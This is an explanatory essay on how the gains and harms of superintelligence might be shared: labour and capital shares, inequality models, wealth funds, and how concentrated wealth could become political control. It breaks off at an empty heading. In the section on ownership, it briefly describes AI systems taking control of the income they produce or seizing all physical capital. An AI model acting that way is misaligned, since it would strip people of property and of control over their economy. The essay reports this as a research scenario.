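# Who would gain and who would be harmed by superintelligence, and the case for binding rules in advance

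## What superintelligence is, and what it means to share its benefits and harms

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would greatly exceed human ability in virtually every field. Nobody has built it, but people already argue about who would benefit and who would be harmed, because a handful of companies in a few countries would probably make it, while its effects would reach everyone. Some want laws, treaties or contracts that settle in advance how the benefits and harms would be shared. Others think rules written so early would be bad. Both sides use terms from computer science and economics.

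### Superintelligence, AGI and transformative AI

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an intelligence that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not qualify, because it beats every human at chess but can do nothing else. A superintelligence would also have to be much better than people at science, running a company, bargaining and persuading voters. Bostrom's definition covers only ability, not who would own such a machine or what they would use it for.

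Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Economists often prefer the term "transformative AI," meaning machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work.

AI can be transformative without being superintelligent. If machines did every paid job about as well as an average person but more cheaply, they would be transformative and would put pressure on wages. Conversely, a superintelligence that its owner kept in a laboratory to design weapons or trade shares might leave most jobs unchanged for a while but still make that owner extremely powerful. Arguments about wages therefore mostly require only transformative AI, while the more alarming arguments about control tend to require superintelligence.

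By December 2026, AI had passed some landmarks that people once associated with superintelligence, but it still fell short at much ordinary office work. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur, which he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it a day later. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, cautioned that the ability behind it may not reach far beyond mathematics and coding. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to animation, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best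 system passed on 2.5% of them in October 2025 and on 16.1% by July 2026, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a newer model, released in November, had already helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. Yet when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the group's standard for an employee.

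How soon superintelligence might arrive depends largely on how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated this from inside Anthropic. It found that capabilities there improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as over the previous twelve months, and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). The findings still led some forecasters to revise their timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher"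 in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have automated researchers and no people than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Such a system need not be superintelligent, but if the forecast is right, anyone who wants rules in place before it arrives has a year or two to write them.

### Four terms from economics

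Capital is anything other than labour that produces income, such as buildings, machines, chips, robots, and the shares that give a claim on them. A baker's oven is capital, and so is a share in a chain of bakeries.

The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to people for their work, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to people for what they own. Suppose a bakery has $100 left each hour after paying for flour and electricity, and pays $60 of that in wages. The labour share is then 60% and the capital share 40%. A baker who owns the oven earns both kinds of income. If a machine does the baking, most of the money goes to whoever owns the machine.

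The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For incomes, it equals the average gap between two people drawn at random, divided by twice the average income. On a street of ten households that each earn $50,000, the gap is always zero and so is the Gini. If five of them instead earn $25,000 and the other five earn $75,000, half of all random draws produce a gap of $50,000 and half produce none, so the average gap is $25,000. Dividing that by twice the average income, or $100,000, gives a Gini of 0.25.

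Economic rent is income above what was needed to bring an investment or activity about, and has little to do with what tenants pay. For example, if the owner of the only coffee stall on a railway platform would have opened it to sell coffee at $4 a cup, but charges $6 because there is no competitor, the extra $2 is rent. The owner of the only superintelligence would be in a roughly similar position in the whole economy, and how much rent it could collect would depend on how soon someone else built a competing one.

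### What can be unequal, and between whom

"Benefits and harms" covers several goods, and a person can have plenty of one and little of another. Income, for example, is different from ownership, which is a claim on whatever produces the income. A family living on a government payment financed by AI profits has an income but no ownership, and a later government can cut the payment. If the family instead held shares in the AI company, it could sell them, leave them to its children or vote with them.

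Superintelligence could also entrench political power. *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who expected early access to superior decision-making tools to make the rich super-rich and help dictators stay in office. He added that advanced AI might greatly extend human life, and death has always been one of the main ways power changes hands. Even a generous monthly payment to every citizen would not stop rulers from using better tools or longer lives to keep power.

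People also differ in their exposure to risk, meaning how likely they are to be hurt when something goes wrong. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 AI experts on 24 risks. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The survey listed the centralisation of power as one risk and inequality and unemployment as another. The experts gave each a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with pragmatic safeguards in place. They judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and developers and governments to be the most responsible for prevention. That mismatch is more informative than the percentages, because a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and an ordinary recession in a large country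 can cost more than that.

The comparisons in this debate are between workers and owners, young and old, women and men, ethnic groups, and countries. None of these divisions is clean. For example, a nurse whose pension fund holds technology shares is a worker and, in a small way, an owner. The data also seldom match these categories. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) measured how closely the share prices of US public companies moved with the use of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Companies one standard deviation more exposed by this measure had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the following six months. The drop was concentrated in non-senior jobs, with no significant change for senior ones. This doesn't establish that the young are losing out to the old, because junior applicants also include older people who have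 just changed careers.

### What makes a rule binding

In this debate, a rule is binding if someone other than its maker can enforce it and its maker cannot simply take it back. This includes laws, treaties and enforceable contracts, but not a company's promise, even a sincere one.

Two of Anthropic's documents illustrate the difference. The Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle risk as its models improve. It includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace. Anthropic wrote the policy and can revise it on its own, and the latest version took effect only in July 2026. The other document is its S-1, the filing that an American company makes before it sells shares to the public. Cotra reports that Anthropic stated in it that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors can sue over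 a material falsehood in an S-1, under securities law that Anthropic cannot change.

Binding rules can still be ended or broken. Parliaments repeal laws, states leave treaties, and the parties to a contract can agree to end it. States may also ignore a treaty that has no inspectors or penalties, even though it legally binds them.

### From a principle to bills

People worried about who would get the gains from AI before the present models existed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, addressed this worry in the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which came from a 2017 conference. The shared benefit principle holds that AI technologies "should benefit and empower as many people as possible". Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, told Conn that the reason to declare this so early is that some person, company or nation will get the technology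 first, and people can still agree that it is not a private good before anyone knows who that will be.

Objections came just as early. John Havens, who directed an initiative on AI ethics at the engineering association IEEE, wanted the wording to make clear that the benefit should not depend on what a country or person can afford. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, objected to "as many people as possible" because such reasoning can excuse severe harm to a small group so long as everyone else gains enough. His point is especially relevant to superintelligence. The principle calls for spreading benefits but does not address who should bear the losses. It is also not binding, and it does not specify who would pay or how much.

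Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in an early blog post, *American Equity*, paying every citizen a few hundred dollars a year and raising the total over time to between 10% and 20% of national output. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) argued that as software takes over more of the work, the price of many kinds of labour falls towards zero and power shifts from labour to capital. Unless policy changes, he wrote, most people will end up worse off than they are today. He also saw a benefit in falling prices. Moore's law is the observation that computer chips became twice as powerful for the same money about every two years, and Altman asked readers to imagine housing, education and food halving in price at the same rate.

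Altman proposed taxing companies and land because taxing wages will not raise much if wages become a small share of income. Each year, an American Equity Fund would collect 2.5% of the market value of every company above a certain size, payable in shares, and 2.5% of the value of all privately held land, payable in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive shares and dollars from the fund each year. At that rate, the fund would collect more than a fifth of a large company within ten years. Altman preferred collecting shares to taxing profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad, and because a citizen who holds shares wants the company to do well.

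He called it a conversation starter, and it has gaps. The largest is that an American fund would pay nothing to a worker in Manila or Lagos whose job went to an American model.

By 2026 such ideas had reached company policy papers and Congress. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had proposed a national wealth fund that would pay returns to citizens. Senator Bernie Sanders wants every major AI lab to put half of its stock into a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), according to Stanford's *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*. President Donald Trump has suggested that the government take a direct stake in AI companies, but as of June the White House had not disclosed its size, Fortune (2026) reported. Some legislators would rather ban superintelligence altogether.

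### Poverty and inequality are different complaints

People who say that the gains from AI should be shared may be worried about absolute poverty, and want nobody to go without food, housing or medicine, or they may object to inequality, the gap between the top and the bottom. The street in the earlier example has five households that earn $25,000 and five that earn $75,000. If AI raised the lower incomes to $30,000 and the higher ones to $270,000, everyone would be richer, but the gap would grow from $50,000 to $240,000 and the Gini would rise from 0.25 to 0.40.

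Altman's posts are mostly about the first complaint, poverty. In *American Equity* he looked forward to a country that guarantees basic needs and has no absolute poverty, and in the 2021 essay he described some inequality as critical to a working society. Conn started with the second complaint, inequality, citing the figure that the eight richest people in the world owned more than the poorest half of humanity.

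Philosophers disagree about how much the gap matters in itself. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, allowed inequalities that most benefit the least advantaged, so he would ask whether another arrangement could have lifted the poorer five households above $30,000. Friedrich Hayek accepted a guaranteed minimum of food, shelter and clothing, but he thought it meaningless to call the outcome of a market unjust. Even someone who agrees with Hayek has a practical reason to watch the gap, because AI cannot make more of everything. It may make bread and television sets very cheap, but the supply of land is fixed. If five households on the street can suddenly bid several times what they could before, the rent on the other five houses may rise by more than $5,000.

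## How income would move from workers to owners

The poorer households' ability to keep up with the rent on that street would depend on where their income came from. Most households live mainly on wages. Wage inequality is limited because each person has only one brain to work with. Ownership of capital can be much more unequal, since one person can own ten thousand machines and leave them all to a child. If AI moves income from wages to capital, inequality is therefore likely to rise even if nobody's holdings change.

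Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model the shift of income from workers to owners in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They deliberately kept the model simple, leaving out how people decide to save and how much monopoly power companies have, so it shows the direction of change but gives no dates or amounts.

### How the model works

A production function is a formula for how much an economy produces from a given set of inputs. Theirs is

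Y = F(K, G(H, AI)).

Y is output, and K is physical capital, which includes chips and robots as well as ovens and trucks. H is human cognitive work, and AI is the cognitive work that AI software does. The inner function, G, combines H and AI into total cognitive work, S. The outer function, F, combines S with K to produce Y. For example, a delivery needs both a truck and a driver, but the driver can be a person or a program.

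Much depends on whether two inputs are complements or substitutes. Complements need each other, like left and right shoes, so a glut of one makes the other more valuable. Substitutes can do each other's job, like butter and margarine. Growiec and colleagues illustrate the difference with a standard formula:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω).

Here β is the weight on human work, and ω measures how easily AI can take over that work. People and AI are complements if ω is negative and substitutes if it is positive. When ω is 1, each unit of AI work replaces a fixed amount of human work. A second formula of the same form combines S with K, but its exponent is always negative, on the assumption that thinking and machinery will always be complements.

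If employers pay each input roughly what it contributes, people receive a fraction β(H/S)^ω of all the money paid for thinking. Suppose β is one half and the economy starts with one unit each of human and AI work, so people get half. AI work then grows to nine units while human work stays at one. If ω is −1, S rises to 1.8 and people's share rises to 90%, but if ω is 1, S rises to 5 and their share falls to 10%.

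### Tool, partial automation, full automation

Growiec and colleagues assume that AI will grow faster than human work, and they ask where income would end up under different values of ω.

If AI remains a tool, ω stays negative. Output rises, but human thinking soon limits how far it can rise. The owners of AI software gain at first, but their share of income then falls towards zero, and inequality moves back towards its level before AI.

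Under partial automation, AI does some essential tasks alone, but people still have to do the rest. Workers move into the tasks that only they can do, and pay there rises through Baumol's cost disease. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, yet barbers earn far more, because otherwise they would find other work. Output grows much more than in the tool case, and AI owners may earn high profits for longer, but income is eventually divided in the same way.

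Full automation begins when AI can do every essential task. People can still contribute, but production no longer requires them, and ω is positive. As AI improves and multiplies, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

| Case | Share of physical capital | Share of human work | Share of AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Settles below 100% | Gets the rest | Falls towards 0% |
| Partial automation | Settles below 100% | Gets the rest | Falls towards 0% |
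| Full automation | Rises towards 100% | Falls towards 0% | Falls towards 0% |

These are long-run outcomes, and the transition to them could be difficult. If AI can do all of a worker's job, that worker will earn no more than it costs to have AI do it. Someone whose job includes an essential task that resists automation, a "weak link", will probably get a pay rise. The authors also expect that a shortage of robots could favour manual workers for a while, since manual work may take longer to automate than mental work.

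### Why chips and robots would earn more than software

AI software earns nothing in an economy that runs on it, because copying software costs almost nothing. Once a company has trained a model that can drive a truck, it can run as many copies as it has chips for, but each copy still needs a truck. Software becomes plentiful while trucks, chips and robots stay scarce, so their owners receive the income.

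The same arithmetic as before shows how strong this effect is. If we start with one unit each of thinking and physical capital, weighted equally, and an exponent of −1, each earns half of all income. If thinking then grows to nine units while physical capital stays at one, output rises by only 80%, and physical capital's share of income rises from 50% to 90%.

Companies already spend heavily on the hardware. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that US net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual pace of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023. Railways are an older parallel. Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that most of the growth railways made possible went to people who traded the goods trains carried, not to railway owners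 or engineers. They add that the developers of a new technology still tend to get more of its product than the average firm does.

For a time, however, AI owners could gain the most. When full automation arrives, AI might be able to operate some of the equipment built for people, such as office computers and tractors, just as well as people do. Until AI is using all of that equipment, hardware will not limit production, and AI owners can charge a high price for their software. Growiec and colleagues expect AI's share of income to rise sharply for a while, by an amount that depends on how much of the existing equipment AI can operate. Because fewer people own AI than own capital in general, inequality could temporarily exceed its long-run level. An AI company that spent its profits from this period on data centres and robots would still be rich after its software stopped making money.

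I would not lean too hard on the zero for software.

Software's share of income falls only if thinking keeps growing faster than physical capital. Growiec and colleagues also assume in their baseline that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, and under their formula software's share would then hold steady. The owners of AI may therefore do better for longer than the table suggests. Workers would be no better or worse off, because this only affects which owners receive the income.

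### From shares of income to people's incomes

A falling labour share increases inequality because capital is distributed far less equally than the ability to work. For the United States, the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel give a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and Growiec and colleagues use the same figures. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The wealth figure is somewhat uncertain, since Trammell and Patel first used 0.83 and lowered it after the UBS report it came from disappeared from the web.

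If everybody held the same mix of assets, a capital share of 100% would raise the income Gini to about 0.75. But poorer people hold a large part of their wealth in their homes, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce chips or robots. Shares in companies are more relevant, and Trammell and Patel put the Gini for publicly traded shares above 0.9. Nobody seems to have measured it directly. They inferred it from how ownership is divided among households. The wealthiest 1% own 54% of such shares, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6% and the bottom half own 1%. Those figures give a Gini of 0.9 if everyone within a group holds the same amount, and the true number is probably higher, because holdings within the top 1% are surely very unequal.

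A small example shows what this does to individual incomes. Ten people earn equal wages. One of them owns 70% of the capital, and the other nine share the rest equally. At first they produce 100 a year and the labour share is 60%, so each earns a wage of 6. The other 40 is capital income, of which the large owner gets 28 and the others get about 1.3 each. Then AI raises output to 1,000 and cuts the labour share to 5%.

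| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wage per person | 6 | 5 |
| Total income of the large owner | 34 | 670 |
| Total income of each of the other nine | 7.3 | 36.7 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.24 | 0.57 |

All ten people are much richer, and the nine small owners have five times their previous income. But the income of a worker with no capital would fall from 6 to 5, even though the economy produces ten times as much. If the labour share fell to zero, the income Gini would reach 0.60, the same as the Gini of capital ownership in this group.

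The wage falls only because output does not grow enough to make up for labour's smaller share. With a labour share of 5%, every worker would earn more than before if output rose above 1,200. Trammell and Patel make the same point about full automation, and they think absolute wages could even be very high in that case. So a collapse in the labour share always makes workers fall behind owners, but it does not necessarily make them poor.

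### Why the gap could keep growing

The example also assumes that ownership stays fixed, which Trammell and Patel doubt. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth concentrates over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Suppose a rich family earns 10% a year on its capital and saves four fifths of that, while a modest family earns 8% and saves half. The rich family's capital grows by 8% a year and the modest family's by 4%, so the ratio between them doubles about every 18 years.

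Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. When the rich bought more machines, there were not enough workers to use them all, so returns on machines fell and wages rose. The evidence mostly supports them. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. Albrecht, replying to their essay in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, also notes that most estimates of the "elasticity of substitution" are well below one. The elasticity measures how readily firms switch between capital and labour when their relative cost changes. Capital's share of income grows as capital accumulates only if the elasticity is above one.

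However, those estimates are based on machines that needed people to run them. An AI that could replace those people would remove the check on returns, which Albrecht finds plausible. In Trammell and Patel's account, if everyone then faced the same taxes, saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the income Gini might settle at, say, 0.95. Unequal saving and returns would push it higher. The highest Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

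Investors may well earn unequal returns, because many of the fastest-growing companies are private and ordinary savers cannot buy into them directly. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. AI could narrow the gap in returns by making it cheaper to pool small savings or value a private company, but Trammell and Patel doubt AI would close the gap.

People who start with nothing would also find it harder to get rich. Today young people build up capital by saving part of their wages, and a founder with a good idea can become richer than people who inherited fortunes. If wages no longer matter much and AI systems start the companies, the main way to acquire capital would be to inherit it. A family that spent its capital might never earn it back.

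### Work that machines cannot do

In the partial automation case, the labour share recovers, so the whole forecast could fail if AI remained unable to do some essential kind of work. Trammell and Patel accept this. They write that if important goods and services still required people, demand for labour "will go off the charts" and the labour share could increase.

The task would have to be essential, though. If customers would do without it or accept a slightly worse machine version, it would not slow the rest of the economy, and the people who did it would have little bargaining power. Displaced workers would also compete for the remaining jobs. A few thousand people with a rare skill might become very well paid, while an easily learned job could attract so many applicants that its pay fell for years before it rose.

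Economists who model this transition get very different results. Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AGI, depending on the scenario. The disagreement is largely about how many tasks will remain hard to automate and for how long, which economic theory cannot settle.

### Work that people want from people

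People might keep paying for human work even if machines could do it equally well. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. This sector could include medicine as well as ballet and live music. A doctor might leave the paperwork and even the diagnosis to AI, but patients might still pay extra to hear the news from a person.

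Imas and his colleagues have some experimental evidence for this. They asked people how much they would pay for an art print, with real money at stake. People would pay much more for a one-off print if a human had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the amount they would pay for the human print fell a lot, while the amount for the AI print stayed the same. Buyers seem to have paid for a connection with the artist, which an artist cannot sell to everyone.

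To keep the labour share near 60% in a very rich economy, people would have to spend something like 60% of their income on the human part of what they buy. Trammell thinks this is unlikely, because new products keep appearing. Someone in Mongolia in 1400 might have guessed that machines would one day give everyone all the yurts, yoghurt and horses they could want, and that people would then spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found countless new things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share. Imas agrees that new machine-made goods could draw spending away from human work, and both say the outcome could go either way. Economists have little data on how much extra people would pay, job by job, to keep a human involved. For now, the relational sector is a reason to doubt the forecast that income will move from workers to owners, but it gives little basis for predicting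 the labour share.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They expect it to take decades to change the economy because companies and institutions adapt slowly. On this view, the labour share may never collapse, and if it does fall, governments will have time to respond.

Growiec and colleagues concede part of this, describing the economic effects of AI so far as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They attribute this to slow adoption and to companies' need to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, during which productivity often dips. Ruan cites a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which found that workers adopted chatbots quickly but earnings and recorded hours barely changed in the first years.

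Slow adoption mainly affects the timing. Growiec and colleagues' main disagreement with the normal-technology view is over whether AI will eventually replace human thinking in every essential task or continue to need it. Early studies of chatbots cannot settle this, because those chatbots were tools, and in the model tools do little lasting damage to the labour share.

### Whether people would still own the machines

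The argument so far assumes that the machines' original owners will keep them. Growiec and colleagues also consider what happens if AI systems come to control the income they generate. Competitive pressure might lead companies to hand more and more decisions to AI, or AI might take control. If AI respected human property, a human economy and an AI economy would grow side by side, and the human share of the total would shrink toward zero. Inequality among people might decline again, because none of them would own the most valuable capital any longer. If AI did not respect human property, it could seize all physical capital and set people's incomes at any level, possibly zero.

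A reader made a similar objection in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, arguing that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, which AI systems would understand much better than human investors could. The reader concluded that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero. This would not require theft, because investors who always know less than the other party to a trade tend to lose money.

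The objection applies mainly to superintelligence, and it is no reason to worry less about wages, since workers lose their income either way and owners may lose theirs too. Growiec and colleagues set aside the possibility of an AI takeover when they discuss policy, and conclude that only spreading the ownership of physical capital, or the income from it, would permanently reduce inequality.

### What labour shares show so far

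The US labour share is at its lowest since records began in 1947. For businesses outside farming, it peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It was still 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*), so most of the fall since then happened long before people began using chatbots at work.

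The decline has sped up recently. The labour share is the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that output. Index numbers for both in the second-quarter edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) imply that the share fell by about one percentage point between the first and last quarters of 2025, and by slightly more in the first half of 2026. The share was 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8% in the second, revised from an initial estimate of 52.9%. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives 52.7% for the third quarter, another record low.

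The latest drop is not good evidence that full automation has begun. In the second quarter, workers lost ground mainly because prices rose faster than pay, at a time when, as Roytburg notes, oil was driving inflation. Labour costs per unit of output rose at an annual rate of only 0.9% by the Bureau's revised estimate, while the prices businesses received rose 7% by its first estimate. Hours worked rose slightly. The third quarter is closer to what an AI optimist would predict, with productivity growing at an annual rate of 4.9% and no increase in hours. But the Bureau's first estimate of that growth was 3.6%, and a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

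A weakness of the measure is that the Bureau cannot observe how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay for work rather than a return on the van and tools, so it assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate the AI boom. They came from a decade of ordinary automation, tighter control of costs and capital spending. He thinks the labour share could fall below 50% if the gains keep going to owners and a small number of firms. There is some evidence that AI is already lowering the labour share elsewhere. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minniti and colleagues that found this effect of AI development across European regions.

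In the 1990s, too, a handful of technology companies made the big investments and took the early profits. Cheaper software later spread through the rest of the economy, and wages then rose. Roytburg sees no guarantee that AI will follow the same timetable, partly because it needs much more capital.

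## How concentrated wealth could become political control

If most income went to the owners of machines, voters could tax the owners and share out the money, but only while they still had power over them. Several writers expect voters to lose that power along with their wages. States might stop needing people's work, and rulers might use machines to police a population that no longer supports them. The first company or country to build superintelligence might get too far ahead for anyone to challenge. People might also hand so many decisions to AI that they lose control without anyone seizing it.

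### Why states have needed ordinary people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that powerful organisations treat people well because people bring in money, as taxpayers and employees, and can threaten whoever is in charge by voting or revolting. A government funded by taxes collects more when its citizens become more productive, so it has a reason to build schools and roads and keep the courts honest. Similarly, Silicon Valley companies did their engineers' laundry because they needed engineers to make money.

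Drago and Laine think states became kinder partly because of Enlightenment ideas and partly because wealth lets a country help its poor. But they think people underrate the role of competition between states. An industrial country needed educated workers and inventive scientists, so countries that offered schooling and some freedom tended to do better. War could have a similar effect. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and that elite held power. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population, and both power and wealth became less concentrated.

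If AI could do the work, a state that spent its money on data centres would instead get ahead of competing states that spent theirs on schools, and would lose almost nothing in a general strike. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, which is the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has over $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet almost three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

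They also suggest treating a rise in the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies and their business customers as a warning sign. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If taxes on AI companies and their business customers reached shares like those oil shares, governments would have much less financial reason to care about everyone else. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley similarly worries that democracy may turn out to be a lucky phase.

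The argument requires full automation of policing, the military and power stations, as well as the economy. If people still do these jobs, they can refuse to work. A few thousand of them might have more leverage than millions of workers do now, though they might use it only for themselves. Wide ownership of the machines would also help prevent political control, because the state would again depend on its citizens for revenue.

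### How well history supports the argument

Oil states provide a partial test. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each, one autocrat had held power since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, attribute the difference to how threatened each ruler felt. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in the early 1970s and had good reason to buy support with hospitals and schools.

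This supports only half of the lost-leverage argument. The Omani government did not need most people's labour, but its fear of a revolt was enough to make it create a welfare state.

The institutions a country has before it finds oil also seem to matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy and little corruption before it struck oil, and its state investment fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. Some researchers doubt that the curse affects democracy at all. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that those that came to rely more on oil and minerals did not become more authoritarian. If AI affects countries as oil does, the United States would at least start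 with institutions closer to Norway's than to Equatorial Guinea's.

The extension of the vote in Britain is a closer parallel, because it involved machines. In 1830, farm labourers in southern and eastern England rioted and smashed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020) linked the riots to places that used the machines. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that constituencies near the riots then elected more supporters of parliamentary reform, and Parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832. The unrest therefore helped to widen the franchise, but the labourers gained little from it. The Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and the government hanged 19 rioters and shipped almost 500 to Australia.

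Mass armies had a similar effect on taxes. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2010) found that countries that mobilised for the First World War raised their top income-tax rates much more than countries that stayed out. Once a government had drafted poor men to fight, it was hard for the rich to refuse to pay more. Nobody could use that argument for taxing the rich if drones did the fighting.

### Repression by machine

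Even a hated ruler needs support from some people, at least from soldiers. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to seize power, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Armed drones would carry out such an order unless someone had designed them to refuse it.

Surveillance software already helps governments prevent unrest. MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* describes research by Martin Beraja and colleagues on facial recognition in China. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new products, so repression and AI progress reinforced each other. However, the governments still needed police officers to make the arrests.

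Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, model a state's choice between buying people off and suppressing them. Their society consists of workers, who live on wages, and capitalists, who own all the capital. Workers can revolt and take the capital, but a revolt succeeds only if enough of them join, and nobody knows in advance how many that is. Leaving aside the direct costs of revolting, the regime's chance of survival is

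(1/β) × (labour income / capital income),

where β measures how strongly the capitalists' income tempts workers to revolt. If β is 2 and the labour share is 60%, the regime has a 75% chance of surviving. If the labour share falls to 40%, the chance drops to 33%.

No single company considers the risk of revolt when it automates, so capitalists as a group end up with more automation than is safe for them. A state that acts on their behalf can limit automation, and it can also either redistribute, which gives workers something to lose, or repress them. Redistribution becomes more expensive as automation spreads, because workers need larger payments not to revolt. Repression costs a fixed share of output, since the state needs an army either way. As machines accumulate, repression therefore becomes cheaper than redistribution, unless repression is very costly or the threat of revolt is very weak.

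The same reasoning applies to a democracy, in which workers outvote capitalists and set the highest tax rate they can. A coup would free the capitalists from the tax, but they would have to pay for repression, and it might fail. When the economy has a very large stock of capital, a coup is worthwhile for them if

1 − t < (1 − x)(1 − R).

Here t is the tax rate, x is the chance that repression fails, and R is the cost of repression as a share of output. If x is 10% and R is 20%, capitalists can expect to keep 72% of output after a coup, so they would prefer a coup to any tax above 28%. If AI cut the cost of repression to 5%, that threshold would fall to 14.5%. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to make repression cheaper, which would strengthen their conclusion.

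The model clarifies the incentive, but nobody has tested it against data, and it leaves out much of what prevents coups. It assumes that capitalists act together and care only about their expected income, but real owners compete with one another, and many of them would fear a dictator who could take their property too. The model also implies that a stronger threat of revolt leads to repression, but in Oman it led the government to provide hospitals. Governments elsewhere have responded in both ways. When Mexican miners feared that machines would displace them, the state repressed them, but after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 the American authorities found new ways to compensate miners.

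Drago and Laine doubt that Oman's path would stay open. A ruler who bought people off could later change his mind, and better surveillance and cheap autonomous drones might make revolt hopeless. Legislators could make such a regime harder to set up by requiring military and police AI to refuse illegal orders, or requiring several officials to approve the AI's use. Those safeguards would work only if courts could still enforce them.

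### A lead that rivals cannot close

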